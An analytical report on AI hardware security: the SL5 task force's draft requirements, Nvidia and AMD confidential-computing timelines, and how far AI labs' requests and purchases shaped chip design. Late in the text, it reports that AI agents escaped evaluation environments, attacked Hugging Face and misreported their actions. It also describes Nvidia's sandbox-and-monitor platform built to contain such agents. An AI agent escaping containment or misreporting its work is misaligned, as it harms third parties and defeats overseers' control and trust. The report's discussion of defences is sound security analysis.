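OpenAI wrote in 2024 that an attacker who breaks into the host should get only unreadable data. An engineer would agree with that aim but could not use the sentence to check whether a finished chip achieves it.

The draft's requirement for memory isolation is much easier to check. The accelerator must prevent the host from reading protected memory, including by direct memory access (DMA), in which one device reads another's memory without involving the processor. The accelerator must control this setting itself, and the host must not be able to override it, even with full administrator rights. Before accepting a delivery, the buyer tests the isolation on a sample of chips.

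The buyer has to design the procedure, which could look like this:

1. Write a known pattern of data into the accelerator's protected memory.
2. Log in to the host as an administrator and try to read the pattern, by DMA and by every other available route.
3. Try to turn off the isolation from the host.
4. Reject the chips if any of the pattern comes back or if the host changes the setting.

Gu and colleagues did something similar when they scanned the H100's register addresses from the host. A Blackwell GPU could block every read and still not meet the draft's requirements, because its isolation depends on the CPU's TEE. The same acceptance check also requires attestation to produce valid proofs and the chip to reject unsigned firmware.

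A test like this gives a buyer grounds to refuse a delivery if the contract mentions it, so Thiergart and colleagues tell buyers to write the accelerator features into their purchase contracts. They also require suppliers to pass security terms on to their own suppliers, which is more useful to a developer that rents its chips. The developer could put the terms in its cloud contract, and the cloud company would have to include them in its contract with the chipmaker.

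The draft still lacks details that a chip architect would need, though a manufacturer of server racks could start work from it. It sets neither a minimum speed for encrypted links nor the number of accelerators they must connect, and it leaves the choice of tamper protection to the buyer. But it requires the metal enclosures around the servers to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, and it names a certification level for the encryption devices between buildings.

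### What a laboratory can do without the chipmaker

Checking signatures on programs does not stop every leak. An attacker who controls the host might run approved operations in an order that sends data out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. A vendor could prevent it with firmware that permits only an approved sequence.

A developer could also solve the problem on its own with fused kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on an accelerator, and fusing combines many small operations into one large program. The developer would allow only fused kernels that it had checked for leaks, both individually and in combination. Thiergart and colleagues say that this avoids involving a vendor but may make the system harder to build. Fused kernels would replace only one of the accelerator features, since a kernel can't give a chip a secret identity or protect it from physical tampering.

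A limit on outgoing data also needs no new accelerator. The draft calls for hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave that caps how much data can leave, so that even undetected thieves cannot get the weights out. A one-terabyte file would take about 12 days to leave at one megabyte per second, but more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. The company can stay under the cap by discarding a model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only its results.

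Because of the cap, each enclave has to fit within one facility, and larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media. Training a model across several sites may become impossible. One speculative workaround in the draft is to carry updates between sites once a day.

Such measures, together with shielded buildings, guards and strict limits on software, could make up for some weaknesses in the chips. They also make it less urgent for vendors to change their designs, as Anthropic's trusted loader does.

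### Who took part, and who has adopted it

The SL5 Task Force has grown quickly since May 2025, and by the time of the draft its technical track alone had 100 members. Thiergart and colleagues thank several people from AI companies by name:

- **Anthropic:** Jason Clinton, Jarrah Bloomfield, Keri Warr and Paul Crowley.
- **OpenAI:** Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer.
- **Google:** Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, and Eric Grosse, a former head of security and privacy engineering.

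The acknowledgement does not mean that these people, let alone their employers, endorse the whole document. The draft names no company that has adopted it. It is a partial first version, so it could not be the basis for a full SL5 certification.

Clinton, Bolina and Venables also appear in the acknowledgements of RAND's 2024 report, and Clinton argued for confidential computing in his 2026 keynote. The similar requests from RAND, the task force and Anthropic therefore partly reflect the views of the same few people, and a vendor should not count them as three separate sources of demand. But AI companies' own security staff helped to test the draft, so it reflects more than an outsider's idea of what those companies need.

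Chipmakers took part too. The task force's page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, lists chip providers in its executive track, alongside decision-makers from AI companies. The page does not name them, and nobody from Nvidia or AMD appears in the draft's provisional acknowledgments. The companies may have discussed product plans in private, but the chipmakers' participation does not show that any of them agreed to build anything.

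### Why vendors have held back

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich. The study argues that private companies are likely to spend too little on security because some of the harm from a breach falls on competitors and on national security.

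The study gives two further reasons that apply to chips. Responsibility for some weaknesses is spread across several vendors and service providers, so each can leave the work to another. Accelerator designs are also secret, which makes it hard for independent researchers to study how well a chip resists side-channel attacks. IAPS thinks current AI hardware probably resists them poorly. If buyers cannot compare how well two chips resist these attacks, they have little reason to pay more for the safer one.

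IAPS proposed a security standard for AI data centres at a time when none existed. Governments could make it a condition of purchases and exports, and companies could use it to prove their security to customers and insurers. NIST has since drafted one, SP 800-239. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the draft guidance lists weaknesses in accelerators and their firmware among the threats.

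Shannon Egan works on new hardware at Deep Science Ventures, a venture company, and with ARIA, the British government's research funding agency. Egan (2025) said in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, that hardware vendors and cloud providers were developing the protocols for securing AI workloads "with limited input from the broader security community". She asked security experts to help with faster attestation, key management, secure links and memory protection, which are much the same features as those in the SL5 draft.

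Egan also described performance and compatibility with existing code as crucial to commercial adoption. That gives vendors a reason to prefer protection that customers barely notice, even if a more disruptive design would be safer. She drew on her experience of assessing markets for new technologies, which is weaker evidence than interviews. Her remark about limited input concerns outside security experts, so vendors could have ignored them while listening closely to OpenAI or Anthropic.

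### Too costly and too slow?

AI companies can object that a company that adopts these requirements will fall behind if its competitors don't, and the experts largely agree. Nevo's essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), describes a "race to the bottom" in which heavy spending on security puts a company at a disadvantage unless its rivals spend too.

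In her 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said that government security clearances take too long for AI companies, that the strict separation of information used in secret programmes would reduce their productivity too much, and that their engineers do not want to move to data centres in the desert. She left open whether a company could continue to run models for users at SL5.

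Nevo and the task force reply that companies should prepare for SL5 now without having to adopt it yet, an approach they call "optionality". Under the draft, a company should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. Thiergart wants to adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones where necessary. She also suggested rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

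This answer works better for procedures than for chips. A company can write a vetting policy in advance and bring it into force within months, but it cannot add an encryption circuit to accelerators it already owns. To switch within six months, it would need to have the secure chips installed or on order, so someone would have to pay for the design and the chip area years before anyone knows whether the protection is necessary. The draft does not estimate that cost.

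Nevo proposes that the US government fund part of this work, with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation supporting research on confidential computing, attestation and protection from physical attacks for AI hardware. He also wants the government to share anti-tamper technology, including some it has so far withheld. The research would aim for at least level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which is well short of a finished product, so a chipmaker would still have to develop the technology further. Nevo leaves open whether the government should then require AI companies to use the results, offer them incentives or rely on voluntary adoption.

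## Which security features Nvidia and AMD shipped, and when

Nvidia has sold three generations of accelerators with confidential computing, each protecting a larger group of chips than the last. It announced the first two, Hopper and Blackwell, before OpenAI published its post in May 2024. A public request from an AI developer could therefore have influenced only the third, Vera Rubin, and the dates make even that doubtful. Much less is clear about the Instinct line from AMD, the other large seller of merchant accelerators.

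| Product | Announced | Reached customers | Main security features added | Customers the vendor named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100) | 22 March 2022 | Systems from October 2022, early access to confidential computing from mid-2023 | Confidential computing on one GPU, root of trust on the chip | Healthcare, financial services, users of shared clouds |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 18 March 2024 | Nvidia promised products for later in 2024 | Encrypted NVLink, confidential computing across up to eight GPUs | Healthcare, financial services |
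| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Rack in March 2025, its confidential computing in January 2026 | First production shipments in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | One TEE across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them | Owners of "the world's largest proprietary models" |
| AMD Helios (a rack of Instinct accelerators) | June 2025, shown again in October 2025 | No confirmed date | No confirmed confidential computing | None confirmed |

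### From one GPU to a whole rack

Nvidia launched the H100, its first Hopper GPU, as the first accelerator with confidential computing. In the press release, which Stockhouse republished as *The New Engine for World's AI Infrastructure* (2022), Nvidia promised to protect both AI models and customer data. Nvidia recommended the feature for shared clouds and for federated learning, which lets organisations such as hospitals or banks train a model together without pooling their data.

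Nvidia laid some of the groundwork in earlier GPUs. According to Nvidia, the Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to make it misbehave. Hopper added an on-chip root of trust and a start-up process that a remote party can check.

Buyers of Nvidia's H100 could not use confidential computing immediately. Nvidia (2022) announced on 20 September that the chip was in full production. Smith (2022), in *NVIDIA*, reported that server makers would ship the first systems in October and that Nvidia's own servers would follow in early 2023. But Nvidia still had to finish new firmware, driver software and an attestation process, and released an early version only in the summer of 2023. Azure opened a preview of confidential H100 machines on 15 November, according to Microsoft's *Preview*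 (2023). The first buyers therefore had the hardware for confidential computing about nine months before they could use it.

Nvidia (2024) listed "Secure AI" among Blackwell's six main technologies. Secure AI added support for "native interface encryption protocols", which Nvidia called critical for healthcare and financial services. Nvidia did not say which interfaces, but servers with up to eight Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink.

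Nvidia also sold Blackwell in a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 of its own Grace CPUs. Confidential computing apparently did not cover that rack, because Nvidia calls Vera Rubin NVL72, which has the same number of GPUs and CPUs, the first rack-scale system to offer it. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, said confidential computing in the new Vera CPU makes a rack-wide TEE possible. Nvidia designed Vera's cores itself, whereas it based Grace on a ready-made core design from Arm. VentureBeat adds that the new rack encrypts every connection among its CPUs and GPUs.

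Nvidia's phrase "full production" is a poor guide to when customers got a chip. The first H100 systems followed a month after Nvidia used the phrase. Nvidia used it again for Rubin in January 2026, in a release that Signal Integrity Journal carries, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) places the first production shipments in the quarter that ended on 25 October, so the gap was at least six months. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion that quarter.

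Nvidia promises a new generation every year. Its announcements about Vera Rubin leave open what security features the later generations will add.

### AMD's less certain position

AMD's clearest contribution to confidential AI is a CPU. Azure's confidential H100 machines combine a protected AMD EPYC processor with a protected Nvidia GPU. When Microsoft made the service generally available, AMD described it as an expansion of AMD's own confidential computing into AI.

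AMD's newest accelerator system is the Helios rack. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia builds confidential computing into every component, while AMD prioritizes open standards for connecting accelerators. VentureBeat also credits both companies with letting customers verify security cryptographically. This comparison of strategies is not enough to establish whether Helios has a TEE.

Helios does show an AI developer influencing a product sold on the open market. AMD built the rack on Open Rack Wide, a specification from Meta. Meta wrote a design that a supplier could follow, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly done for chip security. But VentureBeat mentions no security requirement in Meta's specification, and a vendor can adopt a new rack format without redesigning its accelerator.

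AMD is also a useful comparison because it had access to the same public requests as Nvidia. If its accelerators are a generation or more behind Nvidia's on confidential computing, the requests alone were not enough to produce the feature, and Nvidia's earlier start explains more of the difference.

### Whether the public requests came in time

OpenAI's post cannot have caused the features of Nvidia's Hopper or Blackwell generations. OpenAI published it on 3 May 2024, more than two years after Nvidia launched Hopper and 46 days after Nvidia announced Blackwell. By then Nvidia had given Blackwell's transistor count and manufacturing process and promised products within the year.

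Vera Rubin is a closer case. Nvidia announced its rack-scale confidential computing 20 months after OpenAI's post. Nvidia also said that Rubin was in full production, which indicated that the design was complete. If the design took three to four years, the range that Synopsys gives, it began between January 2022 and January 2023. OpenAI would then have published its post 16 to 28 months into the work, probably after the architecture freeze.

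Rubin's design must have taken longer than the nine months OpenAI claims for Jalapeño. A nine-month cycle would have started in April 2025, 11 months after OpenAI's post, but Nvidia had already shown the Rubin rack at its GTC conference that March. An 18-month cycle, which Synopsys reports for one of its customers, would put the start in July 2024, two months after the post. For the post to have shaped Rubin from the beginning, Nvidia would have had to design a platform of six chips about as quickly as that customer designed one.

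The features also match OpenAI's request poorly. On the most ambitious reading of its post, OpenAI wanted weights that the CPU never handles in readable form, whereas Vera Rubin brings the CPU into the protected area. Neither OpenAI in its post nor Anthropic in its request to hardware designers a year later asked for Vera Rubin's most important advance, encryption across a whole rack. That advance continues what Nvidia began with Blackwell.

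#### The first generation each request could reach

The same arithmetic gives a rough forecast for each public request. The short case is 21 months, based on Jalapeño's nine months to tape-out plus an assumed year for testing, corrections and manufacturing. The long case is four years for the whole process. Both assume that Nvidia begins a new design on the day of the request and ships one generation each autumn, as it did with Vera Rubin in 2026.

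| Public request | Earliest shipment, short case | First generation | Earliest shipment, long case | First generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post, May 2024 | February 2026 | Vera Rubin | May 2028 | Autumn 2028 |
| Anthropic's post, June 2025 | March 2027 | Autumn 2027 | June 2029 | Autumn 2029 |
| Richard Ho's talk, September 2025 | June 2027 | Autumn 2027 | September 2029 | Autumn 2029 |
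| SL5 draft standard, March 2026 | December 2027 | Autumn 2028 | March 2030 | Autumn 2030 |
| Jason Clinton's keynote, June 2026 | March 2028 | Autumn 2028 | June 2030 | Autumn 2030 |

Google DeepMind's May 2024 request is not included because it concerned Google's own TPUs. Of the other requests, only OpenAI's post could have influenced a merchant chip already on sale, and only in the short case. The March 2025 preview of the Rubin rack makes that case implausible. Anthropic and the SL5 Task Force asked for changes to chips that Nvidia has not yet released, so the absence of those changes from Vera Rubin is not evidence that Nvidia rejected them.

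The long case may be too pessimistic, since a chipmaker can add a requested feature to a design already under way. On a four-year cycle, Nvidia would have started work on the autumn 2027 generation in autumn 2023. OpenAI's post would have come about seven months later, quite possibly before the architecture freeze. If that generation lets a developer encrypt weights directly for a chosen GPU, the timing would at least be consistent with OpenAI having influenced the design.

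#### How confidential computing got into the H100

The H100's history suggests that the freeze is not absolute. Nvidia's GPUs already had a protected area of memory for playing films, which stopped most of the chip from copying the decoded pictures elsewhere. A few Nvidia engineers wondered whether the same method could protect computation.

Nvidia first tried it on Ampere, the generation before Hopper. New firmware created a protected area of memory. Only one secure controller could copy data out of that area, and it encrypted everything it sent. The design kept data secret, but it could not hide the program or stop an attacker from tampering with the program or the data. Nvidia built a prototype, and Microsoft let some Azure customers try it.

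The engineers then asked for full confidential computing in the H100, and Nvidia's design teams added it even though the chip was late in its hardware development. The work included a new circuit that restricts which of the GPU's registers the host can see.

A late request can therefore succeed if the vendor wants the feature enough. But these engineers worked inside Nvidia, had a tested prototype and knew exactly which circuits they needed. OpenAI's post came from outside the company, with no tested prototype and no exact list of circuits. The H100 precedent shows that Nvidia could make a late addition to Rubin, but it doesn't make OpenAI's post a likely reason for one.

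### Who else could have prompted the features

Cloud companies' influence on these features is better documented than AI developers' influence. Microsoft said it worked extensively with Nvidia for three years to bring confidential computing to GPUs, including on the Ampere preview and the move to the H100. Microsoft had a commercial interest in this work because Azure could sell machines whose contents Microsoft's own staff could not read.

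The engineers' story could be true even if a customer made a request. Microsoft, for example, may have raised the problem, and the engineers may have found a solution in their video hardware.

Amazon's role is less clear. At Blackwell's launch, Amazon's *AWS and NVIDIA Extend Collaboration to Advance Generative AI Innovation* (2024) promised "the most secure and advanced infrastructure". Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the companies were combining Blackwell with Amazon's Nitro System. This suggests that Amazon wanted to sell security, but Nitro would have kept Amazon's staff out of customers' machines even without a TEE on the GPU.

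Nvidia itself named regulated customers for both Hopper and Blackwell, and Microsoft listed healthcare, finance, government and education as uses for confidential GPUs. Regulated customers' demand may have reached Nvidia mainly through cloud companies, which have little reason to request a feature that none of their customers would use. In that case, the two explanations overlap.

CPU makers' progress may also explain some of the timing. An H100 in confidential mode needs a CPU that can isolate a virtual machine, so Nvidia could not offer the complete feature until AMD and Intel had such processors. The GPU and the protected virtual machine also need a common way to identify each other and exchange keys, for which they use SPDM, an industry protocol for secure communication between devices. Once such a protocol exists, a vendor can support it without any AI developer asking.

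Nvidia follows this standards work closely. *Confidential Computing*, a set of its slides for developers, lists Google, Microsoft, AMD, Intel and Meta as fellow members of the Confidential Computing Consortium. Nvidia cited influence over specifications and alignment with customers as benefits of taking part. Its competitors and largest customers could therefore make requests through the consortium, although the slides do not record any.

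Nvidia could also have added these features in the same order without outside influence. It sold single GPUs, then boards of eight and racks of 72, and a company that wanted to protect its whole product would extend encryption in that order. The Blackwell rack appears to have lacked rack-scale confidential computing because its Grace CPU didn't have the necessary protection. On this explanation, Vera Rubin gained the feature once Nvidia had a suitable CPU, regardless of what OpenAI wrote in 2024.

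#### What private requests would have required

AI developers could have made private requests, and this is more plausible for each newer generation of chips. If Blackwell took three to four years to design, work on it began between March 2020 and March 2021. Anthropic was founded in 2021. OpenAI already existed and ran its models on Azure, so it could have asked Nvidia directly or through Microsoft. But it would have needed to foresee the problem of unencrypted links years before it wrote publicly about chip security, and its 2024 post still did not mention them.

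The same range implies that design of Vera Rubin began in 2022 at the earliest. AI developers grew much larger over the next two years, and by the January 2026 launch Nvidia listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies it expected to adopt Rubin. A private request from a developer in 2022 or 2023 could have arrived in time to influence the design. Such a request would explain why Nvidia gave the feature to its largest rack, where the largest models run, but Nvidia's own plan to protect the whole system would also explain it.

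Of these explanations, cloud demand has the best direct evidence for Hopper, because Microsoft tested the Ampere prototype and worked with Nvidia for years. Cloud providers' influence on Blackwell and Vera Rubin is much harder to separate from Nvidia's existing plans. In their accounts, the executives and engineers don't credit OpenAI or Anthropic with any of the three.

### From hospitals to "the world's largest proprietary models"

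With Vera Rubin, Nvidia changed its description of who benefits from its security features. It had called Blackwell's encryption critical for privacy-sensitive industries such as healthcare and financial services. In January 2026, it said that Vera Rubin's confidential computing protects "the world's largest proprietary models", along with training and inference workloads. Harris used almost the same words in a briefing for journalists and analysts.

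The change is smaller than it looks, because Nvidia had promised to protect AI models in both earlier launches. In the developer slides, it also suggested that a model's creators could allow it to run only on a confidential GPU. Nvidia did not abandon regulated customers either, since the resources in its later developer post on Blackwell include the US security rule for health data and the security article of the European Union's data protection law.

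A launch announcement is also weak evidence of why a feature was built. Nvidia wrote it after finishing the design, to attract buyers, and in 2026 companies with very large models were among the buyers with the most to spend. Even if Nvidia had built rack-scale encryption entirely for banks, it would still have had good reason to mention AI models. Harris' remark likewise covers who can benefit from the feature but not who asked for it.

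In the same announcements, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised Blackwell for "massive performance leaps" and said that Rubin would help OpenAI keep scaling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed Rubin's efficiency, longer memory and more reliable outputs. Neither mentioned confidential computing. Statements in a supplier's press release are polite and carefully chosen, so they may leave out something the developers cared about. Still, these statements fit OpenAI's stated preference for performance per dollar better than the idea that security decided the purchase.

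### The faster route through software

Chipmakers can respond to AI developers' problems much sooner with software than with hardware. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About two and a half months later, on 28 September, Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform to contain such agents.

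Nvidia (2026) cited reports from several leading AI developers that agents had broken out of evaluation environments and sometimes misreported what they had done. Nvidia said such reports helped drive the platform's development, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). Nvidia has made no comparable statement linking confidential computing to OpenAI or Anthropic.

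The platform has two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and networks. Sentry monitors the agent from a BlueField-4, a separate Nvidia chip that handles a server's network traffic. They would work together as follows:

1. An operator writes a policy that grants the agent only the access its task requires. OpenShell can check mathematically whether the permissions exceed the operator's limits.
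2. The agent runs in its sandbox on the CPU. All its network requests go through a supervisor program outside the sandbox.
3. The supervisor checks each request against the policy. It can let an agent read from a service while preventing it from changing anything there.
4. The supervisor keeps the real passwords and access keys, and inserts them only after it has approved a request.
5. The agent's only path to its AI model runs through the BlueField-4. Sentry watches the traffic there and can quarantine the agent if it tries to cross its boundary.

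Nvidia's *OpenShell* describes the first four steps in more detail. Sentry adds protection because an agent that takes over the CPU still does not control the network chip.

Some of these components predate the July incidents, so those incidents cannot have prompted Nvidia to develop them. Waters (2026), in *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents*, reported that Nvidia released OpenShell at the GTC conference in March. In January, Nvidia had presented the BlueField-4 as one of the Rubin platform's six chips and promoted it as a trusted control point for large data centres. In September, it combined this existing software and hardware with a new monitoring program. The July incidents may still have accelerated the launch and shaped how Nvidia presented it.

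Anyone can download OpenShell and run it on other companies' processors, but Sentry requires supported hardware. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that Sentry works only on Nvidia's own servers for now and that Nvidia has given few details about its containment. A developer with an older server can install OpenShell immediately but may need new equipment to get Sentry's independent monitoring.

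Nvidia also had commercial reasons to move quickly. The incidents had started a debate about slowing AI development, which could reduce demand for its chips, and the company argued for speeding up safety research instead. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Develops Tools to Tackle Rogue AI Risks* notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang expected rigorous evaluation to multiply by ten the computing power needed to develop a model. A product that makes such testing safer also helps Nvidia sell chips. AI developers' failures may have influenced Nvidia more than their requests did.

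Sentry resembles the kill switches and sensors that OpenAI's Richard Ho called for in September 2025. Nvidia launched it a year later as a monitor with a way to stop agents, using a network chip instead of adding sensors to the accelerator. Ho may have influenced it, but HotHardware found that the platform's partners included Anthropic and Microsoft but not OpenAI. HotHardware attributes this to OpenAI now competing with Nvidia in AI chips.

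## What sales records and supply contracts show about the labs' buying power

Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic create much of the demand for Nvidia's accelerators, but they rent most of the ones they use from cloud companies. Their announced agreements with Nvidia and AMD gave them capacity, money and promises of joint engineering, but none of the announcements mentions chip security. A vendor has a commercial reason to build a feature for a lab if it would otherwise lose sales worth more than the feature costs. How much a lab can demand therefore depends on how much it buys, where else it could buy, and who else would buy the chips if it left.

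### Direct and indirect customers

In its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) distinguishes direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy its products through direct customers. Server makers, distributors, cloud companies and some AI model makers buy directly. Indirect customers include other cloud companies and model makers, ordinary companies and public bodies. A lab that only rents accelerators may be neither, because the cloud company buys the hardware.

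US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not the customer's name.

| Period | Direct customers with 10% or more of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| Quarter to July 2025 | 23% and 16% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | 16%, 15% and 13% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 16% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 14%, 11% and 11% |

The October figures come from Libnanews' *Nvidia: Who buys its data centre equipment?* (2026). The news site points out that a direct customer may be a server maker that builds for several companies. Nvidia's largest direct customer in the July 2026 quarter spent about $15 billion, enough to get Nvidia to consider almost any request. But if that customer was a server maker, it would have had little reason to ask for confidential computing unless its own customers did.

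Nvidia considers who uses its chips as well as who buys them directly. Its *Segment Information*, part of the annual report for the year to January 2026, estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe. A lab can therefore matter to Nvidia's planning even if it never orders from Nvidia directly.

Nvidia also divides its data-centre revenue into two groups. "Hyperscale" covers sales to public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. The other group covers sales to industrial companies, other enterprises and AI clouds (specialist firms that rent out accelerators). Hyperscale customers provided $48.7 billion of the $89.0 billion in the July 2026 quarter, or 55%. Their share was 56% in the following quarter, down from 69% a year earlier.

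*Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026) reports the same split in approximate terms. The split understates the large clouds' importance because they also rent capacity from the AI clouds, which Nvidia named as one source of growth among customers beyond hyperscalers. A lab's request may therefore have to pass through two companies, such as a large cloud and the AI cloud it rents from, before it reaches Nvidia.

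A single buyer's share can change quickly. In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia moved one unnamed company into the hyperscale group and revised its past figures to match. The difference between the old and revised hyperscale figures gives a rough history of that company's purchases, which rose from $0.3 billion in the July 2025 quarter to $8.4 billion two quarters later, then fell to $5.2 billion. If the reclassification explains the whole difference, the company's share of data-centre revenue went from under 1% to 13% in six months. One quarter's share is therefore a poor guide to a buyer's influence over a design that takes years.

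### The labs' share of final demand

Nvidia gives two hints about the labs' share of its revenue. It says that some indirect customers each account for 10% or more. It also estimates that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so it is probably the company Nvidia means.

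These hints are too vague to give a figure, so any estimate has to assume what share of each group's hardware serves independent labs. "Independent" here excludes the model teams of cloud and consumer internet companies, such as Google's and Meta's. The percentages below are assumptions, applied to Nvidia's revenue figures for the July 2026 quarter.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of hyperscale hardware that serves labs | 10% | 25% | 40% |
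| Amount, out of $48.7 billion | $4.9 billion | $12.2 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Assumed share of other data-centre hardware that serves labs | 15% | 35% | 55% |
| Amount, out of $40.3 billion | $6.0 billion | $14.1 billion | $22.2 billion |
| Total | $10.9 billion | $26.3 billion | $41.7 billion |
| Share of $89.0 billion | 12% | 30% | 47% |

The low case is plausible because cloud companies use many accelerators for their own products and rent others to thousands of ordinary businesses. A remark by Jensen Huang in August 2026 supports the high case. According to Nvidia, he said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout" and that several labs were now expanding at once. Huang was arguing that demand had broadened, so he had a reason to exaggerate how narrow it used to be. In its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia had already called spending by model builders a "growth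 pillar" and named seven of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nvidia negotiates with each lab separately. If the largest lab made up half of the labs' combined demand, it would account for 6% to 23% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. It would rival any of Nvidia's direct customers at 23%, but at 6% it would be an important customer whose requests Nvidia could still turn down.

### What the labs have signed

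AI companies usually measure these deals by the electrical power the equipment draws, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Agreement | Date | Size | What the vendor offered besides chips | Joint engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Nvidia, letter of intent | 22 September 2025 | At least 10 gigawatts | Investment of up to $100 billion | Coordinate their product plans |
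| OpenAI and AMD | 6 October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | Warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares | Share expertise to improve both companies' product plans |
| Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia | 18 November 2025 | $30 billion of Azure capacity, with an option to go up to 1 gigawatt | Investment of up to $10 billion from Nvidia and $5 billion from Microsoft | Adapt future Nvidia architectures to Anthropic's work |
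| Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio campus | August 2026 | About 4.25 gigawatts | Guarantees of up to $105 billion | None announced |

#### OpenAI and Nvidia

Under the September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of systems, starting with Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026. The companies said they would "co-optimize" OpenAI's models and infrastructure software with Nvidia's hardware and software. That gave OpenAI a channel to Nvidia's engineers, but the stated purpose was to make the models run well. The letter was not a purchase contract, and two months later Nvidia warned investors that it might never reach a definitive agreement.

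The arrangement has since changed. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia as part of a larger funding round. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's payments for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, which is the most concrete commitment so far.

According to Nvidia, SB Energy, a developer of energy projects and data centres, will build the campus in nine phases and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Under its guarantees, Nvidia will cover defined parts of the lease and power payments if OpenAI defaults. The guarantees end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

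With this deal, OpenAI gave up most of its freedom to buy from AMD or other suppliers for one of its largest planned sites. But it would have been a good time to ask for new security features. The first phase should open in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028, and over 20 years the campus will probably need several generations of chips that Nvidia has not yet designed. Nvidia's summary of the deal covers credit, power and exclusivity, but mentions no requirements for the chips.

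#### OpenAI and AMD

AMD gave OpenAI an unusual incentive to buy its chips. OpenAI received warrants, which give it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at a fixed price of one cent each. It earns the warrants in stages as its purchases grow from one gigawatt to six and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600. If OpenAI met every condition and AMD's shares were at $600, its stake would be worth $96 billion.

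OpenAI had more bargaining power over AMD than over Nvidia, because AMD needed a well-known customer to show that its accelerators were a serious alternative. AMD was willing to give OpenAI a tenth of its shares, so it would probably have considered adding an encryption engine too. OpenAI could have made some of its purchases conditional on attestation or encrypted links. The published conditions cover volume, share price, and technical and commercial milestones, but AMD has not disclosed all the details of the milestones.

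The agreement came too late to change the first chips. AMD planned to deliver the initial gigawatt in the second half of 2026 with its MI450 accelerators, whose design must have been nearly complete by October 2025. But the two companies described a partnership over several generations of chips, so those supplied for the later five gigawatts could include features that the MI450 lacks.

#### Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia

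Anthropic's agreement with Nvidia contains the clearest public promise to adapt future chips to a lab's needs. The companies said they would work together on design and engineering to improve the performance, efficiency and total cost of ownership of Anthropic's models, and that Nvidia would optimise future architectures for Anthropic's workloads.

That gives Anthropic a way to make requests to Nvidia's architects before a design is final, which its public appeal of June 2025 did not. A feature requested on the day of the announcement could appear in a finished chip by August 2027 on the 21-month schedule used earlier, or by November 2029 on a four-year schedule. If a later generation of Nvidia chips adds a feature described in Anthropic's design guide, such as encrypting model weights so that only the accelerator can decrypt them, this agreement will be a plausible cause.

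The agreement is small relative to Nvidia's sales. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* calls it a $30 billion compute pact, but Anthropic pays that sum to Microsoft over several years, and only part of it will reach Nvidia. Nvidia's data-centre business earned about $30 billion a month in the July 2026 quarter.

#### How firm the orders are

Nvidia's accounts suggest that these announcements are less binding than they sound. In July 2026, Nvidia had only $3.2 billion of revenue still to record under contracts longer than a year, equal to about 3% of one quarter's revenue. It had already received or billed nearly all of that money. The hardware for a multi-gigawatt deal presumably arrives through a series of shorter-term orders, often placed by a cloud company or server maker.

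A lab with loose purchase commitments can order less from a vendor that ignores its requests for a new feature, but the vendor cannot count on the lab's future orders when it decides whether to fund that feature.

### Where a buyer's power comes from

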